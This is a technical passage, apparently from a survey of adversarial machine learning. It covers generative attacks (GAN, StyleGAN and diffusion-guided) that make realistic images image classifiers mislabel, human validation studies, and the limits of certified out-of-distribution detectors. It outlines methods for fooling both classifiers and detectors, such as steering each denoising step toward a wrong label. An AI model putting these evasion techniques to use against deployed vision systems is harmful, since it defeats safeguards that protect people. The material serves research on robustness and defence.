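Song and colleagues hired judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each picture, a judge picked the digit it showed or pressed "N/A" if it did not look like any digit. To check this method, the researchers also submitted ordinary MNIST digits, and the majority vote of five judges matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

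In their main test, Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 misclassified images of each of the ten digits.

| Certified classifier | Generated images whose intended label the judges confirmed | Certified limit on errors from L∞ changes of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
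| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 86.6% | 35.0% |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8% | 5.8% |

The 88.8% in the last row is the share of images the judges saw that really showed the intended digit. The classifier had already mislabelled all the images they saw, because the search discards its failures. The figure therefore measures whether the labels were valid, not how often a search from a random code ends in a mistake, so it can't be compared with the certificate's upper limit of 5.8% on attack success.

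The result does establish that many such images exist. Kolter and Wong's classifier had certificates for 94.2% of MNIST images, but it mislabelled nearly 8,900 pictures. Those pictures all lie outside the certified neighbourhoods of correctly labelled images of the same digit. Song and colleagues write that "this does not mean the original defense is broken", because they had changed the rules for the attacker.

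The confirmation rate was above 80% on both classifiers for every digit except 1, for which it was 48.3% on one and 57.3% on the other. This may be because a stray stroke can easily turn a 1 into something else.

Song and colleagues also tested whether generated digits are harder to spot than real digits altered enough to fool the same classifiers. They let a standard attack make larger changes until it succeeded about as often as the generator, which took changes of up to 0.31 for the Raghunathan classifier and 0.2 for the other. Judges then saw an attack image beside an ordinary MNIST digit and had to pick out the fake, so guessing would give 50%. The generated digits were harder to spot, but judges still picked them out 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% and 87.6% for the altered digits.

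Networks trained on attacks to make them more robust, but without certificates, did no better. In these tests, the attacker had to make the network give a specific wrong label. The judges confirmed 85.2% of the images for the MNIST network, 84.2% for the house-number network and 91.1% for a network that classified celebrity faces as male or female.

### Finer control over the picture

A small step in the latent code can change the whole picture, sometimes into something unrealistic. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to the earlier attack in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* and replaced its generator with StyleGAN, which has separate controls for broad features and fine detail. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the "style" values of different layers set the camera's viewpoint, the furniture, and the colours and materials. Separate "noise"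 values set small details without changing the composition.

The attack starts with an ordinary generated picture. It computes how the classifier's loss changes with each style or noise value, shifts every value by a small fixed step, and repeats until the classifier errs. This usually took two to ten steps when any wrong label was acceptable. The attack doesn't limit pixel distance, and Poursaeed and colleagues note that this distance is large even when the original and altered pictures look alike.

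In the human check, three judges labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, cars and cats. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the pictures with altered noise values and 98.7% of those with altered style values. Other judges, asked whether pictures were real or generated, called 74.3% of the noise-altered pictures and 70.8% of the style-altered ones real. They said the same of 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN pictures, so the attack added little that people could notice.

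Poursaeed and colleagues then tested 800 altered pictures of cars and cats on an ImageNet classifier protected by randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5. The classifier correctly labelled 63.1% of the clean pictures, 37.8% of the noise-altered ones and 21.7% of the style-altered ones. The researchers describe this as breaking a certified defence, but their attack, like the Shadow Attack, did not contradict any certificate.

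After training on the altered pictures, a scene classifier that had mislabeled all of them labeled 78.4% of such test pictures correctly, and its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. Training on images from the older attack instead lowered clean-image accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on the three data sets that Song and colleagues had used. The gains from training on altered pictures hold for pictures made by the same method, but an attacker can switch to another generator.

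### Steering a diffusion model toward the wrong label

Most recent attacks use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. Developers train a network to predict the noise they have added to real images. The model then runs this network repeatedly, subtracting part of the predicted noise each time. Users can steer the result at every step. For example, they can use a separate classifier to compute which small pixel changes would make the unfinished picture look more like a cat, and add a little of that change at each step to produce a cat.

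An attacker can use the same mechanism with two labels that disagree. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do this with an existing diffusion model and no further training. Suppose the picture should show a cat and the target should answer "dog". At each of 1,000 steps:

1. The diffusion model removes some noise, guided toward "cat". This gives a slightly cleaner picture x̄.
2. The attacker asks the target classifier which direction of change in x̄ most increases the probability of "dog", and moves the picture a short way in that direction:

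   x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇ log p(dog | x̄).

∇ is that direction of steepest increase, s is a strength the attacker sets (0.3 in the experiments), and σ² is the variance of the noise at that step.
3. If the attacker wants the result to resemble a particular photograph, they use a weighted blend to copy in the regions that matter most for recognising it.

After the last step, the attacker adjusts the starting noise in the direction of "dog" and runs the process again, three times in all. The next round of denoising tends to remove changes that look like stray noise, so the changes that remain mostly fit the picture. Huang and Tang think this also explains why their images withstand defences that try to clean up an input.

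Huang and Tang tested the method on ten classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time against ResNet-50, a standard network, when the attacker had full access to it. Against a classifier protected by randomized smoothing, it succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a standard attack that makes small pixel changes. Huang and Tang do not report certified radii, so we don't know whether the wrong answers came with certificates, as they did under the Shadow Attack.

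They measured the quality of the pictures with automatic scores and do not report asking people what the pictures showed. The success rate may therefore include pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. For example, if the guidance is strong enough to turn the cat into a dog, "dog" is the right answer, but the attack is still counted as a success.

### Starting from a photograph, from noise or from words

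Other diffusion attacks edit a real photograph. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat keeping the picture close to the original and fooling classifiers as conflicting goals. An attack that pursues both at once tends to raise its success rate by making the picture look less like the original, so they pursue the goals one after the other.

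In the first stage, the attackers train a small set of added weights until the diffusion model reliably reproduces the photograph, even when its starting noise changes a little. They then run the denoising process in reverse to find the starting noise from which the model would rebuild it. In the second stage, they adjust that noise over ten rounds to raise the error of a classifier they have full access to. They also steer the last denoising steps toward an image that the classifier gets wrong.

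On 1,000 ImageNet images, the stronger version fooled classifiers that the attacker had no access to between 74.8% and 88.0% of the time on average, depending on which classifier had guided the attack. The ten classifiers misclassified unmodified photographs 6.8% of the time, so a few points of the success rate required no attack. The goals still conflicted. A gentler version, which changed the model's internal representation of the text prompt instead of the starting noise, scored 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and fooled unseen classifiers 62.1% of the time. The stronger version scored 0.69 and succeeded 88.0% of the time.

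An attacker can also build an input from a text prompt, without setting pixel values or needing a photograph. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) calls such attacks *natural language-induced*. The attacker looks for prompts that lead an image generator to draw a recognisable object in conditions that confuse a classifier. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" can be enough.

| Attack | Starting point | What the attacker adjusts | How the researchers checked the pictures |
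|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Random code and a chosen label | Latent code | Five people judged each label |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Random code, or a photograph that StyleGAN can imitate | Style or noise values | Three people judged each label, for scenes, cars and cats |
| Huang and Tang | Random noise, with or without a reference photograph | Every denoising step and the starting noise | Automatic quality scores |
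| Jiang and colleagues | A photograph | Starting noise or prompt representation | Automatic similarity and quality scores |

An edited photograph keeps its original label as long as the edit preserves the content, but the label of a picture generated from noise or a text prompt is correct only if the generator produced what the attacker requested.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) counts eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers, face recognition or object detectors. Many of the attacks edit an existing image, as Jiang and colleagues do, and others steer the denoising steps. Some produce patches for printing, including T-shirt designs that hide the wearer from a person detector. An attacker could use these in front of a genuine camera, without access to the data it sends. The survey compares attacks by success rate, transfer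 to other models, number of queries, fluency of text and ability to evade defences, but not by whether people still agree with the label.

### Patterns that mean nothing

If an attacker drops the generator and searches over pixel values directly for a high score, nothing keeps the picture realistic. Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images this way. Their evolutionary search randomly changes a collection of images, keeps the ones that the classifier scores higher, and repeats. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

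Some later attacks still produce unrecognisable images by accident. Poursaeed and colleagues report that a few of their coarser style changes did this, which helps explain why people confirmed the labels of style-altered images less often.

A meaningless pattern is useful to an attacker only where no person looks at the input. It might open an unattended face-recognition lock, but it wouldn't help get an ad past a spam filter, because the recipient must be able to read the ad. Realistic pictures work in both settings, and most research since 2018 has focused on making them.

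### What holds these attacks back

The picture can stop matching its label during the search. Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to the starting noise of a diffusion model can alter what the picture shows, so they devote a whole stage to preventing this. The faces that Poursaeed and colleagues generated show a subtler form of the problem. To make a classifier confuse men and women, their attack removed some men's beards and made some women's faces more masculine, which changed the features that people use to judge the label. They had people check the labels of other generated images, but not those of the faces.

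Stronger guidance makes drift more likely. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) tries to limit drift by placing the harmful changes in a second, less prominent object, so that the main subject remains recognisable. The paper discusses an earlier attack that steers the generator toward the region where the true class and the wrong class overlap. People may well disagree about what such pictures show. Even on the data sets that Song and colleagues used, which have simpler images, all five judges gave the same answer for only around half of the generated pictures.

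An attacker who lacks access to the target usually attacks a substitute classifier and hopes that the picture also fools the real one. According to *IDATA* (2026), attacks that make small pixel changes often fail to transfer because they exploit quirks of the substitute, while larger changes to a picture's content tend to transfer better. Transfer rates vary widely. Song and colleagues took generated digits that fooled one hardened network and tested them on the two certified classifiers, which still labelled 77.1% and 84.3% correctly. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier to 63.0%, but hardly affected the other.

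Diffusion attacks transfer better to other classifiers. Images that Huang and Tang made against ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, about half the rate on ResNet-50 itself. Jiang and colleagues reported a higher transfer rate, but they used different classifiers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Their attack was much weaker against one classifier that had been hardened by training on attacks, succeeding 42.1% of the time. Even at a 50% transfer rate, an attacker who can submit five different pictures has a 97% chance that at least one works, assuming their chances are independent.

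People have to check the labels, but a search that queries the classifier hundreds of times cannot include a human check at every step, so people judge the images at the end. The test on two certified classifiers required 100,000 judgements, five for each of 20,000 images. This work falls mainly on researchers who want a reliable success rate, since an attacker who needs only one good image can check it without help.

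In *SCOOTER*, the most thorough human study so far, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people whether pictures looked tampered with, not what the pictures showed. They collected more than 34,000 ratings for six attacks that edit photographs, three by changing colours and three with diffusion models. The attacks targeted a version of ResNet-50 hardened against small changes. Participants rated real and attacked images from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and an attack counted as unnoticeable if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2. All six attacks failed this test.

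Base pay for the study's 346 participants comes to about £930, at the recommended £9 an hour for an 18-minute session. Screening adds to the effort, since only 74 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment provided usable ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could do part of the work, because it consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues left out attacks that generate pictures from scratch because their definition compares each picture with an original. They also require that people not notice the alteration, a stricter condition than many attackers face.

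## Refusing inputs that lie far from the training data

A generated picture violates the provenance premise because it is not a clean input with a small change. A classifier might be able to enforce the premise by abstaining whenever an input looks unlike its training data. Inputs drawn from a different source than the training data are called out-of-distribution, and researchers have designed many detectors for them.

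The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A network gives each of K classes a score f_k(x), and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))).

The confidence is the highest probability the network gives to any class. With ten classes it can't fall below 10%, its value when the network gives every class the same probability. The system abstains when the confidence is below a chosen threshold, so this method works only if the network has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

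### Confidence far from the data

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks become almost certain of their answers far from the data. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The network's confidence then approaches 100%. The proof has four steps:

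1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Within a region, each score is a linear function plus a constant, f_k(z) = v_k · z + a_k.
2. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, and the number of regions is finite, so beyond some α the ray stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, which changes at the constant rate v_k · x. For almost every x, a single class has the highest rate.
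4. The lead of that class over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

If two classes have rates of 2 and 1 and equal constants, the lead is α. The confidence is then 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have exactly the same v_k in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this assumption failing in a normally trained network. If it holds, no confidence threshold can catch all far inputs. Dividing the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common adjustment, doesn't help, because the highest score's lead still grows without limit.

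The theorem does not directly apply to images, because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these inputs. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so a typical input is a mostly white square with coloured specks.

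They also tried to train the problem away. One method added noise images to the training data and taught the network to give every class the same probability on them. A stronger method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searched around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trained on that point instead. They then measured the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers:

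| Input | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise lowered the networks' confidence on noise, but an attacker who changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 could undo nearly all of the gain. ACET withstood that attack. Neither method made a difference on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs of other kinds of object, so the low confidence the networks had learned for noise did not carry over to unfamiliar photographs.

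### Mixing in a density estimate

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the formula for the probabilities. Their model treats each input as coming either from the clean source, i, or from some other source, o:

p(y|x) = [ p(y|x, i) · p(x|i) + (λ/K) · p(x|o) ] / [ p(x|i) + λ · p(x|o) ].

- p(y|x, i) is the ordinary softmax probability of label y.
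- p(x|i) and p(x|o) are density estimates, which measure how common inputs like x are in each source.
- λ is the expected number of out-of-distribution inputs for each clean one. Meinke and Hein set it to 1.
- 1/K is the probability of each label for an out-of-distribution input, since such an input favours no class.

The result depends on the ratio r = p(x|i) / (λ · p(x|o)). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by λ · p(x|o) gives

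p(y|x) = (r · p(y|x, i) + 1/K) / (r + 1).

Suppose there are ten classes and the network is completely certain of its label, so that p(y|x, i) = 1. When r = 100, the input looks clean and the combined confidence is 99%. The confidence falls to 55% at r = 1 and to 10.9%, close to the minimum, at r = 0.01. The most likely label stays the same throughout, so the classifier's accuracy does not change.

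To make r shrink far from the data, Meinke and Hein built each density from 100 bell-shaped components and required the components for the other source to be wider than those for clean inputs. A component of width σ falls off as exp(−d²/2σ²) at distance d from its centre. If a clean component of width 1 and a component of width 2 for the other source share a centre, the ratio of the first to the second is, apart from a constant factor, exp(−0.375d²). This is about one in a million at d = 6 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ at d = 10. As an input moves away from all the training data, r goes to zero and the probability of every label goes to 1/K. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no label's probability can exceed (1 + ε)/K, for any chosen ε. This holds even if the underlying classifier is a ReLU network that gives one label almost all the probability.

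A second guarantee covers a whole ball. For every x within distance R of a chosen point x₀,

p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

Here b is an upper bound on p(x|i)/p(x|o) inside the ball. To calculate it, Meinke and Hein assume the worst case for each component separately, with every clean component R closer to x than to x₀ and every other component R further away. With ten classes and λ = 1, limiting confidence to 11% requires b to be at most about 0.011. They measure straight-line distance, rescaled to fit the variation in the training images.

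They tested this guarantee on 200 images of random noise. Around each one they calculated the largest ball in which the confidence provably stays below 11%, then searched that ball for inputs that would fool other detectors. A detector failed if the search found an input that it scored as more typical of the training data than the median test photograph. On CIFAR-10, eight of nine rival methods failed on at least 90% of the noise images. The exception was ACET, which has no guarantee. The combined model was almost as accurate as an ordinary network, with an error rate of 5.8% against 5.6%.

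The guarantee is much weaker near real pictures. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) acknowledge in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the density model cannot give meaningful guarantees around inputs that resemble the training data. Random noise is an easy case, but an attacker could start from a photograph instead.

### Certified low confidence around other photographs

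Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted guarantees for photographs as well as noise. Their training method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the network's confidence within a small L∞ neighbourhood of an out-of-distribution image, and trains the network to lower that limit. They used 50 million pictures from a large web collection as out-of-distribution examples. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For one picture of a chimpanzee, which is not among CIFAR-10's ten classes, they proved that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value could raise the classifier's confidence above 22.7%.

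The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the chance that a random clean image gets a higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution one. Random guessing would score 50%. To compute the guaranteed AUC, Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the confidence on each out-of-distribution image with its proven upper limit. They also reported the AUC under the best attack they could find, which is an upper bound on the worst-case AUC.

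The strictest version of GOOD had a guaranteed AUC of 99.0% on CIFAR-10 when the other images were random noise, but 54.2% when they were CIFAR-100 photographs. It also had lower confidence on clean photographs, which reduced its AUC on CIFAR-100 without any attack to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the web collection, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes even after filtering. A network trained to have low confidence on a ship in that collection will also have low confidence on a similar ship in CIFAR-10. A gentler version, GOOD80, enforces the confidence limit only on the 80% of training examples that are easiest to tell apart from clean images.

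Results on digits show the same contrast. A digit classifier trained with GOOD, without any letters in its training data, was on average only 27.1% confident on letters, compared with 98.4% on digits. An ordinary network was 91.5% confident on letters. But the guaranteed AUC for letters was 3.3% for changes of up to 0.3, so there is almost no guarantee that the classifier's confidence would stay low under attack.

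GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, because the intervals become too wide in deep ones, and this limits accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed that limit by splitting the work between two networks. An ordinary deep network chooses the label, and a small five-layer network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p(i|x) that the input is clean. The combined model, ProoD, computes

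p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x)).

Only the discriminator needs a certificate. If p(i|x), its estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution, stays below u throughout a neighbourhood, the confidence there cannot exceed 1/K + u(K − 1)/K, whatever the deep network outputs. With ten classes (K = 10) and u = 0.2, the limit is 28%.

ProoD also avoids the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, whose confidence grows as inputs move away from the training data. The discriminator's last hidden units are never negative, and Meinke and colleagues force all the weights applied to them to be negative. As an input moves outward along nearly any ray, at least one of those units keeps growing, so the discriminator's score falls without limit and p(i|x) goes to zero.

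The comparison used CIFAR-100 photographs as the out-of-distribution images and allowed changes of up to 0.01. The table includes Outlier Exposure, a standard method that trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated pictures.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 90.0% | below 1% | 0% |
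| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | below 1% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |

ProoD kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and gave nearly as strong a guarantee as GOOD did. Its last two figures are less than a percentage point apart, so a better attack could barely lower its result. On larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, its guaranteed AUC was 57.5% against flowers, 65.7% against cars and 67.4% against aircraft.

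But a system in use needs a fixed confidence threshold, and the guarantee then becomes almost useless. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that ProoD accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs. At that threshold, it also accepted 48.0% of unattacked CIFAR-100 photographs and 99.7% of attacked ones. The proven upper limit under attack was 99.9%. An AUC of 46% means that an attacked CIFAR-100 photograph gets a lower confidence than a clean CIFAR-10 photograph nearly half the time, but a threshold strict enough to use this difference would refuse a large share of the clean photographs. Meinke and colleagues state that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful bound at a threshold that accepts 95% of clean photographs.

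### Why a realistic picture gets through

Like ordinary certificates, GOOD and ProoD protect neighbourhoods, but the ones they protect surround sampled out-of-distribution images. A security claim based on them would need its own version of the provenance premise, that every hostile input is a picture from a known out-of-distribution collection, changed by at most 0.01. An attacker with an image generator has no reason to respect that limit either.

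The guarantees carry over to collections that the networks never saw in training, including CIFAR-100, so the networks did not just memorise their examples. However, the published percentages are averages over ordinary photographs that nobody selected to cause trouble, and an attacker can look for the exceptions. Calculating the limit on confidence around each input as it arrives does not help either. If the network is already confident about an input, the limit is at least as high as that confidence, and the calculation does not show whether the confidence is justified.

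Meinke and Hein's theorem about distant inputs applies more widely, since it covers every point far enough from the training data, whether or not anyone has sampled it. It is therefore well suited to unrecognisable inputs such as static. But if a realistic generated picture resembles clean photographs closely enough, r is large and the formula returns almost exactly the ordinary network's output. If that network assigns 99% probability to "dog" for a picture of a cat, the combined model will assign nearly the same probability. This conclusion comes from the formula and not from an experiment, because Meinke and Hein tested noise and photographs from other collections, but not generated pictures of the classifier's own classes.

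A more accurate density estimate would not solve the problem, because it would be even more likely to accept a convincing imitation of a clean photograph. The estimate measures how typical an input is of the training data and does not check whether the classifier labels it correctly. The same problem arises with the test set attack, which uses genuine photographs similar to the training data instead of generated images.

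Generated pictures also have an advantage against detectors that reject low-confidence inputs. Song and colleagues' search favors pictures to which the classifier gives a high probability of the wrong label, and the detector compares that same probability with its threshold. A picture that the classifier mislabels with high confidence therefore tends to pass the detector, even if the search wasn't designed to evade it.

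### When likelihood misleads

Meinke and Hein's bell-shaped components describe photographs only crudely. Some modern generative models can calculate a likelihood for any image, a number meant to show how probable the image is under the model, and a classifier could instead refuse images with a low likelihood. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this rule can fail even without an attacker. In their best-known example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Meinke and Hein mention such overconfident likelihoods as one reason for choosing a simpler density that they could control far from the data.

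One later explanation is that in high dimensions, the most likely point can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if 3,072 random values are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where every value is zero, some 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical draw. Yet nearly all draws lie at a distance of about 55 from that point, and no one would ever see one near it. By analogy, a model of photographs may give a smooth, simple picture a high likelihood but almost never produce it. On this view, a detector should also refuse inputs whose likelihood is unusually high.

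Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in a 2021 paper that errors in the models are a more plausible cause of these failures, since even a small error in the estimated density can spoil detection. They also proved that no detector can guarantee better results than chance against every possible source of inputs. Which explanation is right matters for designing detectors, but it matters less for realistic generated pictures, because their likelihood can be both high and typical.

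### Distance inside the network

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two images resemble each other, so other detectors measure distance in a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a label. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, called SPADE.

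For each training image, SPADE measures the distance to a near neighbour of the same class. It keeps only the largest of these distances and fits a curve to them. Extreme value theory shows that the largest values from many different sources follow one of a few standard curves. For each class, the fitted curve gives a cut-off distance that genuine members should rarely exceed. When the classifier assigns a new input to a class, SPADE measures the input's distance to that class's training images and abstains if that distance exceeds the cut-off.

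The guarantee concerns a training image of class c that an attacker alters so that the classifier assigns it to class c′. To pass the test, the altered image must end up close to training images of class c′. Suppose that D is a distance that separates nearly all pairs of images from the two classes, t is the cut-off, and the representation moves by at most L times the change in the image. Then, with high probability, either SPADE abstains or the size of the change is at least

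(D − t) / L.

If D = 1.0, t = 0.4 and L = 2, a successful attack must change the image by at least 0.3. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or inputs made from scratch. Like the margin detector of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the theorem relies on the distance part of the provenance premise.

The experiments used a simple one-step attack with pixel changes of 0.001 to 0.004, at most about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. To catch 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, SPADE had to refuse about 54% of genuine ones. A plain nearest-neighbour rule without the fitted curve did equally well. The attack targeted only the classifier. SPADE measures only how close a picture's representation is to the training images, and a stronger attack could also move that representation toward training images of the wrong class.

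### When detection can be learned

The failures so far might reflect poor detectors rather than a limit on what any detector can do. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined that limit in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In their setting, a learner trains only on clean examples, then must separate a mixture of clean and out-of-distribution inputs with an error as small as desired.

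Uniform learnability means that a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of sources that the assumptions allow. Non-uniform learnability is weaker in that the learner always finishes, but the number of examples it needs depends on the clean source and may have no upper limit across sources.

| Assumption about the two sources | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
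| They do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A known gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the clean inputs lie within a known distance of each other |
| They do not overlap, and one of them has a suitably smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and the clean inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |

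As the first row shows, two sources can be hard to separate even if they never produce the same input, because a finite set of clean examples fits infinitely many possible pairs of sources. If a learner accepts the points between its examples, it may be accepting inputs from the other source, but if it refuses them, it may refuse nearly every new clean input.

The learner can solve this problem if it knows a distance τ such that every out-of-distribution input is more than τ away from every clean one. It can then accept all inputs within τ of a training example and refuse the rest, so it never accepts an out-of-distribution input. It refuses some clean inputs at first, but fewer as it sees more examples. Images meet the extra condition for the stronger result because no two points in the CIFAR-10 cube are more than about 55 apart.

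The learner could still need far more examples than anyone could collect. With τ = 0.5 in pixel distance, it would refuse a photograph unless a training photograph lay within 0.5 of it, and even two photographs of the same object may be farther apart than that. Measuring distance in a network's internal representation could bring similar pictures closer together, but then the gap would have to exist in that representation, where an attacker can try to close it.

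The more serious difficulty is that attackers need not leave a gap. Altering a clean photograph by less than τ violates the assumption. A realistic generated picture can violate even the weakest assumption in the table, because if a camera could have taken the same picture, it lies in the region of clean inputs and the two sources overlap. The smoothness condition does not help in that case, since it also requires that the sources do not overlap.

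Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work well in practice because the benchmark data have convenient properties and the test inputs are average cases. Both explanations are plausible when unusual inputs arise by accident, such as when a medical classifier receives a scan from an unfamiliar machine, but an attacker chooses the inputs and has a strong incentive to avoid the average case.

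### Attacks aimed at the detector

Detectors without guarantees have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Meinke and colleagues retested published networks from ACET and from ATOM, a method that trains on the out-of-distribution pictures that are hardest to detect. An earlier paper had reported near-perfect detection for these networks under changes of up to 8/255. With changes of at most 0.01, less than a third of that size, the AUC of the CIFAR-10 version of ATOM fell from 93.7% to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs. For the CIFAR-100 versions of both methods, it fell to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 version of ACET did much better, at 80.5%.

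The earlier attacks had failed because training had made the confidence almost flat around out-of-distribution images, which often left the attacks no slope to follow. Meinke and colleagues got around this by starting from many points, including a reduced-contrast version of each picture, and by adding a random search that needs no slope. They suspect that even stronger attacks exist for the networks that withstood these.

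*RODEO* (2025) reports similar results. Without training on attacks, its detector's AUC on two tests fell from 83.0% and 71.2% to zero under a 1,000-step attack. With such training, the AUC started lower, at 75.6% and 61.5%, and fell to 37.8% and 29.0%. The training thus reduced performance on unattacked inputs, and the detector still ranked most attacked inputs above clean ones.

Training only the classifier on attacks leaves the detector vulnerable. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial two-dimensional problem that has a perfect solution for both classification and detection, and concludes that training must include attacks on both clean and out-of-distribution inputs. Attacks on clean inputs matter because they can make genuine inputs look unfamiliar, so that the system refuses honest users. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025)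 cites earlier evidence that attacks on both kinds of input significantly reduce detection accuracy.

Researchers now routinely attack the detector's score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), which adds noise to steady that score, tests detectors against 40-step white-box attacks at several strengths. These attacks follow the gradient of the underlying score. An attacker who knows about the noise could average over many noisy copies of an input, as Ghiasi and colleagues did to obtain large certified radii for wrong labels.

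These tests start from an existing image and limit how far the attacker may move it. An attacker with a generator can search more widely. For example, the attacker could add a term to Song and colleagues' loss that rewards a high familiarity score from the detector. The attacker would then be searching for realistic images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

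## Guarantees when inputs may come from anywhere

If a classifier is right every time it answers, it does not matter where its inputs come from. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) made this the goal of a public contest. A defence had to label any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle correctly or abstain, and a single confident mistake would defeat it.

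### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest to fool classifiers that distinguish birds from bicycles. Attackers would receive the source code and weights of every defence. They could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine images in an editor or produce new ones with a generative model. At least three people would judge each image, and an attack would count only if all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The bird or bicycle had to be real, complete and unobstructed, which ruled out toys and paintings. The organisers would discard ambiguous images, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and unrecognisable ones, such as random noise.

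A defence could abstain on every attack, but to rule out defences that abstained on everything, the organisers required each one to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly and abstain on the rest. Each defence also had to withstand every previously submitted attack. The first to last 90 days would win half the prize money.

The contest began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that change pixels slightly and one that rotates and shifts the picture. Scores counted only the 80% of pictures on which a model was most confident. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted pictures right, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% against all three. The organisers started to verify the result and prepare the main phase, but there is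 no sign that the main phase opened.

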